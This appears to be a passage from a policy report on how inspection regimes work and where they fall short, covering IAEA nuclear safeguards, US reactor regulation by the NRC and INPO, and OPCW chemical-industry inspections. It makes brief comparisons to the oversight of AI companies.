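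Cameras can't cover every pipe and valve, and a state can try to fool the inspectors. The IAEA's glossary lists methods such as replacing fuel with dummy assemblies, falsifying shipping records and borrowing material from another plant for an inspection. Unannounced visits make borrowing harder. Seals and cameras work only if inspectors can return to check them. After a long gap, the IAEA loses what it calls "continuity of knowledge" and has to re-establish what material is there.

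### What Iraq and North Korea revealed

These methods apply to material that inspectors know about. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover. Iraq had also secretly irradiated its own uranium in an inspected reactor and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

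More precise accounts would not have exposed Iraq's enrichment programme, because Iraq had left it out of them. The MIT slides link the failure to detect it to inspectors' habit of not asking too many questions, though they call this an overgeneralisation and cite Taiwan as a counterexample. The habit was understandable, because the agreement limited the IAEA to requesting the minimum information it needed.

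In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, inspectors' analysis of samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex contradicted this. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had done this on several occasions, which suggested that it might have more plutonium than it admitted.

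American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, describing the sites as military, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April.

The two cases exposed different weaknesses. In Iraq, inspectors had missed a weapons programme in a country they visited regularly. In North Korea, they detected a false declaration within a year but could not enter the sites where they might have found conclusive evidence.

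### The Additional Protocol and managed access

In 1993, the IAEA began reviewing how it could check that a state's declaration of its nuclear material was complete as well as correct. It could take some steps under its existing agreements, but others required new legal powers. In May 1997, its Board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could sign on top of their safeguards agreements to grant those powers. The IAEA's own account cites both Iraq and North Korea as reasons for the changes.

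A state with an Additional Protocol must declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to check these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust. Enrichment leaves tiny particles that are very hard to clean up, so a few specks of highly enriched uranium can be evidence against a claim that a plant has made only reactor fuel.

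Article 7 of the Protocol lets a state ask for managed access during these visits, an approach that inspectors of chemical plants also use. The state can limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements or stop the spread of knowledge useful for weapons. But the IAEA must still be able to carry out the checks it needs to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activities. A state might cover a control panel, for example, but let inspectors take samples from the floor beside it.

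Brazil, which had no Additional Protocol, faced a similar problem in 2004. Kuperman and colleagues recount that inspectors at its Resende enrichment plant found large parts of the equipment behind walls and coverings, which Brazil used to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA can handle such a case by drawing a separate material balance area around the secret process and measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out. It can then check for missing uranium without learning how the machines work.

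| Question | Ordinary safeguards agreement | What the Additional Protocol changes |
|---|---|---|
| What is watched? | Nuclear material in peaceful use | Adds mines, research, equipment factories and other buildings |
| Who checks? | The state keeps accounts and the IAEA verifies them | Gives inspectors access to more places |
| Who sees the findings? | The state, the Board and IAEA staff who need them | Little |
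| Who can order a stop? | The Board can demand urgent action, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions on all states | Nothing |
| What does a breach cost? | Loss of IAEA assistance and any penalty the Security Council agrees on | Nothing |

The Protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 136 states had it in force by the early 2020s, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. If inspectors find no sign of diversion or undeclared activities anywhere in one of these states, the IAEA may conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The state can then benefit from fewer routine checks at some declared plants.

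Kuperman and colleagues object that this replaces a measurement with a judgement, because nobody can be certain that a country has no secret plants. Their objection is strongest for countries with large stocks of separated plutonium. Elsewhere the change seems reasonable. For example, a state that diverts spent fuel can't use its plutonium without a reprocessing plant, so inspectors may learn more by looking for a secret one than by counting the same fuel again.

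### Iran since June 2025

Iran has tested nearly every part of the inspection system. An exile group revealed its undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Sanctions followed, and a 2015 agreement then limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors much more access. The United States left that agreement in 2018. Iran later exceeded the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

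Inspectors' continued visits to the declared plants were still very useful. In 2012, analysts cited by Kuperman and colleagues estimated that Iran would need at least two to four months to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium at Natanz. Inspectors visited every two weeks on average, so they would probably have noticed an attempt there in time, but they could not count on detecting one at a secret plant.

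On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran has not let them into any of the bombed ones. Further strikes hit nuclear facilities during the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

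In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in Iran (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Power-station fuel is low-enriched, so Bushehr is not the main danger. Iran has declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan but has never let inspectors see it. The IAEA said in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

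Then there is the uranium that Iran had already enriched. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the stock, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency can't establish its present size, composition or location. Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60%. At that level, the calculation is:

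440.9 kg × 60% ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The IAEA aims to detect within a month the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. By November 2026, its inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. Nothing they have reported shows that Iran has moved it to a weapons programme, and some of it may lie under rubble, but the IAEA can't rule out either possibility.

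Iran argues that it can't be expected to allow routine inspections as normal while under attack. In September, it called them "materially impracticable" in these conditions (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)). Its ambassador told the Board in November that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, but the argument has some merit. Inspectors and plant staff could be in danger, one of the governments demanding access had bombed the sites, and Iranian officials have long feared that information given to the IAEA would reach their enemies.

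The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that, according to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, no technical reason currently prevents access. Grossi told the Security Council in October that granting it was "Iran's legal obligation". INFCIRC/153 does let a state restrict inspectors for longer if unusual circumstances require it, but the state and the IAEA must then promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job. This supports a temporary compromise over dangerous sites much better than it supports refusing all access to them for a year and a half. The IAEA seems to be aiming for such a compromise, since it asked Iran for "incremental steps" in its November report (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

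### What inspectors leave to governments

No state is known to have built a bomb with material taken from a declared plant while inspectors were checking the accounts under a comprehensive agreement. Deterrence may explain part of this record, because a government can't be sure that its theft will stay within the measurement error, and one suspicious result may bring more inspectors. But governments may also find a secret plant more attractive, as Iraq did. Even with the Additional Protocol, inspectors need some reason to look in a particular place, and they often depend on satellite images, defectors or foreign intelligence services for it.

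The system also covers countries very unequally. The IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and only about particular items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty (Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Most countries with nuclear weapons therefore face the lightest inspection. Better instruments can't correct this, because it is a political choice built into the treaty.

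Politics also determines what follows a finding. Baruch had wanted punishment that no great power could block, but the Security Council's permanent members still have their vetoes. When the Board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on the country to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme the following year and kept inspectors at Yongbyon, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, 13 years after the inspectors' warning.

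A state could prepare to build a bomb without deceiving anyone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and its safeguards agreement lasts only while it is a member. A government could build an enrichment plant, accumulate a large stock of enriched uranium under inspectors' seals, declare every kilogram and then give notice.

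## Regulating nuclear power in the United States

The IAEA checks whether nuclear material has gone missing, but each country decides whether its own reactors are safe enough to run. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor, keeps inspectors at every plant and can order any plant to shut down. The companies that run the plants also inspect one another through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Neither the NRC nor INPO existed in 1946, when private companies could not own reactors.

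### Secrecy from creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology and put a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of it. The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing nuclear material and using it for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government paper. Officials did not have to classify it first, as they normally do with documents, and it stayed secret until the AEC released it.

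In 1953, companies told Congress that they could not develop nuclear power without the government's classified data. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the NRC, explains that Congress opened the field the next year mainly for prestige, because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence and gave them much of the information they needed. Weapon designs remained "born secret", meaning they were classified from the moment they were created.

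A 1979 case showed how hard it was to enforce secrecy about nuclear weapons. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and the Progressive, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his article. The government sued to stop it, arguing that the article contained restricted data, wherever Morland had found it. In March, a federal judge forbade the magazine to publish. But the government couldn't stop other people from doing the same research, and in September a local newspaper printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped the case, and the Progressive published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government may treat a citizen's own ideas as "born secret", meaning classified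 from the moment they exist.

The law delayed Morland's article by several months. Even after it was published, its readers had no plutonium, which is one reason controls on nuclear material have remained more effective than controls on nuclear knowledge.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The 1954 Act charged the AEC with making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC's leaders knew that a serious accident could ruin the industry, but they also worried about strict rules. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

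The conflict became obvious in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, a new type of reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to conclude that it could run safely. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the AEC's chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, and the AEC granted the permit. After the reactor reached full power, a cooling problem melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues consider the later alarm about Detroit exaggerated. They are probably right, but the AEC did not know when it approved construction that an accident would do so little harm.

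In the 1960s, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half:

6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 times as much work per employee

The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Public trust was also falling. In 1971, a federal appeals court held that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The next year, the AEC had to abandon its plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine because the site was unsuitable, as the state's geologist and other critics had argued.

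James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its battles and would act as a "referee". Critics still compared the AEC to a fox guarding the henhouse. During the energy crisis of 1973–74, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. In 1974, Congress gave the promotion of nuclear power to the Energy Research and Development Administration and its regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The change appealed both to people who thought the AEC too lenient and to people who thought it too slow.

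### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Confused by their instrument readings, the operators sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Two decades of studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people left their homes, and one poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it.

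The NRC had concentrated on the danger of a large broken pipe, but operators had turned a small fault into a disaster. According to Walker and Wellock, similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. One such malfunction had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The commission accused the NRC of focusing on licensing over safety and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" among its senior staff. Congress had separated regulation from promotion in 1974, but many former AEC employees still worked at the NRC.

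### How the NRC oversees a plant

Under the traditional licensing procedure, a company needs two approvals. To get a construction permit, it submits a safety analysis of the proposed plant, and NRC staff and the advisory committee review the analysis. It can't load fuel until the NRC has examined the finished plant and issued an operating licence. Construction can therefore begin before every safety question is resolved, but the company may have to make expensive changes to an almost finished plant. A later procedure combines the two approvals, and in March 2026 the NRC completed a third procedure for advanced reactors.

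After Three Mile Island, the NRC expanded its recent resident inspector programme and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. They have an office there, and the company must let them in as freely as its regular employees. They can walk into the control room at night, read the maintenance records or watch a repair, so the NRC learns about things the company would not have thought to report. Inspectors may also come to see the plant's staff as colleagues. To reduce this risk of capture, the NRC has limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

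**Public dockets.** The NRC puts licence applications, inspection reports and safety evaluations in a public online library, though it can withhold trade secrets and security details. The NRC also keeps a public file on rule changes, and the text of a reactor rule it completed in October 2026 lists the employees to call with questions. An outside engineer can therefore check much of the NRC's reasoning, but cannot do the same for CAISI's tests of unreleased AI models.

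**Graded penalties.** Since 2000, the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to sort problems into four colours, from green for very low safety significance to red for high. More serious findings bring more inspections and the attention of more senior officials. The NRC can also fine a company, order a shutdown or revoke a licence. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. A shutdown usually costs a company far more than a fine because the plant has no electricity to sell.

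The NRC designed this system under heavy political pressure. In 1994, consultants working for several utilities reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees they surveyed described retribution for refusing. In 1997, Congress's auditors complained that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on measurable risks. The NRC's chair said it was already planning to do so. The NRC first tried the new system at eight reactors. The industry praised it, as did a former safety director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC.

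### How the industry inspects itself

Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) lists its main programmes as evaluations, training, analysis and assistance. Under the analysis programme, INPO collects reports of malfunctions and circulates the lessons, which nobody had done before the accident.

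INPO sends a team to evaluate each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other plants, who watch the operators and maintenance crews at work. They compare the plant with the best in the industry, while the NRC's inspectors mainly check whether it meets legal requirements. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Its president has traditionally presented the ratings at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating.

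The mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, companies have little choice about joining.

INPO does not publish its reports or ratings. The NRC can see the evaluations, but a federal appeals court has allowed it to withhold INPO reports from the public. Confidentiality encourages plant staff to speak frankly to the visiting engineers. It also prevents outsiders from knowing how often INPO misses a problem or how long a company ignores its advice.

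| Question | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| What is watched? | Reactor designs, operations, security and radiation doses | How well managers and staff run the plant |
| Who checks? | Government reviewers and resident inspectors | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants |
| Who sees the findings? | The public, apart from trade secrets and security details | The company, its peers, the insurer and the NRC |
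| Who can order a stop? | The NRC | Nobody |
| What does a breach cost? | More inspections, fines, a shutdown or loss of the licence | Higher premiums and pressure from other companies |

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study based on more than a hundred interviews, gives the best-known explanation of why companies accept oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another bad accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against every plant, so each company had a stake in how the worst plant was run. INPO turned this common interest into professional standards and enforced them through the disapproval of other executives. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation".

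Devanney gives more weight to the financial motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the reactors must help pay for a major accident at any one of them, which he compares to a "suicide pact". In 1979, however, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. That was small compared with the value of a working reactor, so the fear of losing public support was probably the stronger motive.

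### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

In March 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, with little effect. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, that the company's recovery plan would not work because senior management was at fault. The company's chairman and president soon left, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

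INPO's supporters have good reason to count this as a success. Pate, speaking for an industry that had lost patience, could tell a private company to replace its leaders, which a government agency would find awkward to do. But the board listened when the plant was already closed and losing money. INPO's earlier warnings to the company, without an NRC order behind them, had not been enough.

Both the NRC and INPO failed to recognise dangerous corrosion that developed over several years at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. In one spot, only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. INPO teams had visited while the damage developed, and NRC inspectors had worked at the plant daily.

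The NRC also had a specific warning. Inspections at similar reactors had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid, and in late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The agency then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC eventually fined the company more than $5 million, but the two-year closure cost it hundreds of millions.

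The two layers of oversight were less independent than they seemed, because both relied heavily on the company's assurances about a part of the reactor that their staff had not examined. Splitting the AEC had also not removed the temptation to protect the industry's finances.

### The charge that regulation made reactors too expensive

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), that accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". According to the order, companies completed 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this drop to the NRC's practice of charging applicants by the hour and its attempts to remove even the most remote risks.

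Reactors certainly became slower and more expensive to build. Walker and Wellock compare Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, which got its operating licence in 1960, four years after its owners applied to build it, with Seabrook in New Hampshire, which took from 1973 to 1990. Yankee Rowe cost $39 million for 175 megawatts, and Seabrook more than $6 billion for 1,150:

$39 million ÷ 175,000 kW ≈ $220 per kilowatt

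$6 billion ÷ 1,150,000 kW ≈ $5,200 per kilowatt

General prices rose a little over fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so Seabrook's real cost per kilowatt was still about five times as high. Changing safety rules clearly caused some of the delay, but there were other causes. Massachusetts, for instance, refused to help plan an evacuation around Seabrook, and the NRC could not force it to.

The order's comparison also leaves out demand, since the NRC can approve only the reactors that utilities apply to build. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in electricity use slowed and labour and loans became more expensive. By 2010, utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but a recession and cheap natural gas then made most of these projects unattractive. The regulator may have caused part of the fall in demand, because a company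 that expects the process to take 17 years may never apply.

Longstreth and colleagues blame both the market and the regulator. They point to Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only two reactors from that wave to be completed. The builders used the combined licence, which was supposed to save time, but then needed 180 small design changes, each of which had to go through the NRC's amendment process. Existing plants still became more productive under strict oversight, going from just over 60% of their maximum possible output in the 1980s to more than 90% by about 2000. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, so some of what makes a reactor safer also makes it more profitable.

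### What has changed since May 2025

The order requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. To enforce these deadlines, it caps the fees the NRC can collect. It also calls for staff cuts, less work for the advisory committee, lighter inspections and a rewrite of all the NRC's regulations by 23 November 2026.

By September 2026, the rewrite involved 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). One proposal, on reactor licensing, ran to 553 pages, and Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes it as perhaps the most consequential in a generation. Another would replace the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable"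 with fixed thresholds. The NRC completed its first major change to the reactor rules under the order in October (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants can now use test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already tested, though they must still meet the NRC's own requirements. In November, the NRC also limited the advisory committee's reviews mainly to new or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

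Inspections have changed faster. In March 2026, the commissioners approved a plan that, with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026)). Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The NRC argues that plants have performed well for 25 years and that inspections in some areas found very little. By 2028, the companies will also take over from the NRC in running the mock attacks that test plants' guards, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the government was interfering with a supposedly independent regulator.

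Reviews have become quicker. The NRC finished its technical review of a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11% under budget. Trump's order can't be the only reason, because that review began in 2024, before the order, and Congress had already passed two laws to speed up licensing. The NRC lost a net total of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly to voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors. A shorter deadline with fewer reviewers could recreate the AEC's problem of the 1960s, or lead staff to approve what they haven't had time to understand.

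The order also states that the NRC has failed at "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", although Congress removed promotion from the regulator's duties in 1974. A 2024 law does direct the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and a regulator can weigh a technology's benefits without becoming its advocate. Doing so is harder when the president can dismiss a commissioner, as Trump did with Christopher Hanson in 2025. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour faster licensing, warn that the NRC must remain visibly independent for the public to trust the new reactors.

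### When industry self-policing worked

INPO had advantages that other industries may lack. Its members had just seen an accident at one company damage all of them. They were also mostly utilities with local monopolies, so they could tell each other about mistakes without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, so they have more to lose by admitting mistakes or showing restraint.

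The inspectors knew the work from their own plants, could see it being done and used a common standard. Their findings went to chief executives and an insurer, who could act on them. Anthropic's outside reviewers may have comparable expertise, but they don't report to a group of rival companies with a financial stake in the findings.

INPO also needed the NRC, which could close a plant if its owner ignored its peers, as Philadelphia Electric discovered in 1987. Davis-Besse suggests that this threat is much less effective if the regulator hesitates to act on it. The two bodies now work together closely and jointly prepared the country's latest report under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety (NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026)), so the public can't treat INPO's approval of a plant as a fully independent opinion.

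The inspection cuts of 2026 will make INPO's evaluations more important while reducing the NRC oversight that backs them. The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the plants' good record, but the plants earned that record under the fuller inspections. Kaptur and Murray asked the agency what decline in performance would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed. Without a threshold set in advance, officials could dismiss each new problem as an isolated case.

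## Inspecting the chemical industry

An NRC resident inspector can watch one power station for years, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has about 5,000 industrial sites to cover and planned 210 visits to them in 2026. Its task comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since April 1997. The Convention has 193 members and bans chemical weapons completely, but it allows a huge civilian industry to make plastics, medicines and pesticides, often from substances that can also be used to make weapons.

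### A ban on a purpose

The Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of chemicals. Under Article II, reproduced by the legal database PacLII, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack.

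Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A plastics company may hold 100 tonnes of it, but an army that puts the same phosgene into shells has a chemical weapon. Outsiders can check whether the quantity of a chemical fits its stated purpose. A hospital laboratory with five tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient, for example, could not credibly say it was for medical research.

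This definition has the advantage of covering poisons nobody has invented yet, but it requires inspectors to infer a purpose from what they can see. Prosecutors can also stretch it, as they did when they charged a Pennsylvania woman with using a chemical weapon for smearing irritants on a romantic rival's door handle. In 2014, the US Supreme Court threw out her conviction, holding that Congress had not meant the law that implements the Convention to cover a local assault.

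### The three schedules

Since nobody can investigate intentions at every chemical plant, the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules. These determine what governments must declare and which sites inspectors may visit routinely. A chemical on none of the lists is still illegal as a weapon.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains that Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but small markets, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones. It excludes plants that make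 only hydrocarbons or explosives.

The site and inspection figures in the table come from the annual report for 2024 by the OPCW (2025).

| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Sites liable to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for research or medicine, any amount for work on protection | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and also to make mustard gas | 1 tonne (lower for some other chemicals) | 229 | 42 |
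| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other facilities | Acetone | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,441 | 137 |
| Total | | | 5,072 | 200 |

The threshold for inspecting a site is usually higher than the threshold for declarations. For example, the inspection threshold is 10 tonnes for thiodiglycol and 200 tonnes for phosgene.

At the 2024 rate, the average interval between inspections would be:

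Schedule 2: 229 ÷ 42 ≈ 5.5 years

Other facilities: 4,441 ÷ 137 ≈ 32 years

The OPCW gives more weight to riskier sites when choosing where to inspect, so the actual intervals vary. All 200 inspections together took 2,223 inspector-days, less than the roughly 2,500 a year that the IAEA's model agreement would allow at a single large plutonium plant. The OPCW therefore relies on deterrence, since a company can't be sure it won't be inspected next.

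In a November 2025 budget decision, OPCW members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The 2027 figure would restore the pre-pandemic level, but reaching it depends on funding, and 32 members were behind on their contributions at the time of the decision.

### One inspection from notice to report

Suppose a company in England makes 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. It reports this to the UK National Authority, the government office that collects such information from about 350 organisations a year (UK National Authority's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025)). The office then sends the country's declaration to The Hague.

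The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms, describes what happens if the OPCW selects a site for inspection. The inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice before arriving at a Schedule 2 plant. British officials telephone the company at once and meet the inspectors, usually a team of two to four, at an airport. The officials read the inspectors' mandate and check their equipment against an approved list. Two officials and a technical adviser from the Porton Down defence laboratory then stay with the inspectors throughout.

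At the plant, a manager briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, because the declaration doesn't describe how the company makes its products. The inspectors then agree on a plan with their hosts and look at production units, control rooms, warehouses and waste treatment. They may also ask to see the first-aid room, presumably because a stock of nerve-agent antidotes would be suspicious at a factory that makes ink solvent.

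Inspectors then check three years of records, comparing production and purchases with sales, use, waste and remaining stock, much as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. They also look for any sign that the plant has made a Schedule 1 chemical. They have up to 96 hours for all this and another 24 to write a preliminary report. The company can correct mistakes in the draft and point out confidential details. Before the inspectors leave, British officials make sure that they have erased their computers' hard drives. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

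Inspectors grade the problems they find. Most are small errors in a declaration, such as a wrong address. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a plant that the company failed to declare. An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not balance the accounts or did not get enough access to rule out forbidden production. In 2024 the OPCW recorded no uncertainties and 11 issues, and asked for further information in 108 cases. Three of the sites were not subject to inspection but had appeared to be because of errors in their declarations.

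This is a good result, but the test was fairly light. Inspectors took samples for chemical analysis at only six of the 200 sites. Plants in the fourth category get five days' notice of an inspection that lasts no more than 24 hours, although some of them could change products more easily than a specialised Schedule 2 plant. Ordinary companies also have little reason to make nerve gas, and a government that wanted some would probably avoid a declared commercial site.

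Both the exporting and the importing country declare shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Of 807 large transfers declared for 2023, the two countries' figures disagreed on 567, or 70%. Many of these discrepancies may be innocent, for instance when goods leave in December and arrive in January, but a real diversion would be hard to spot among them.

### How chemical companies helped to write the rules

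The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it would bring foreign inspectors into their plants. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), advised the negotiators during the 1980s and later lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The companies wanted the public to stop associating their industry with poison gas, and they preferred to help shape the inspections rather than leave the design to diplomats. They also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because members may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention. The association estimated that this could cost American firms about $600 million a year.

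From the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments organised trial inspections, many of them at working plants, and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Companies learned from the trials which documents inspectors would want and which processes they needed to hide. Governments also worried about revealing secrets at their military sites. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, but by 1991 it wanted limits too. Britain had meanwhile held practice inspections at its military bases and used what it learned to develop managed access.

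Managed access consists mostly of simple measures. The British guide suggests covering unrelated equipment, logging off computers, clearing papers from desks and limiting how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. In "random selective access", the inspectors choose which building or filing cabinet to examine, and the company opens only that one.

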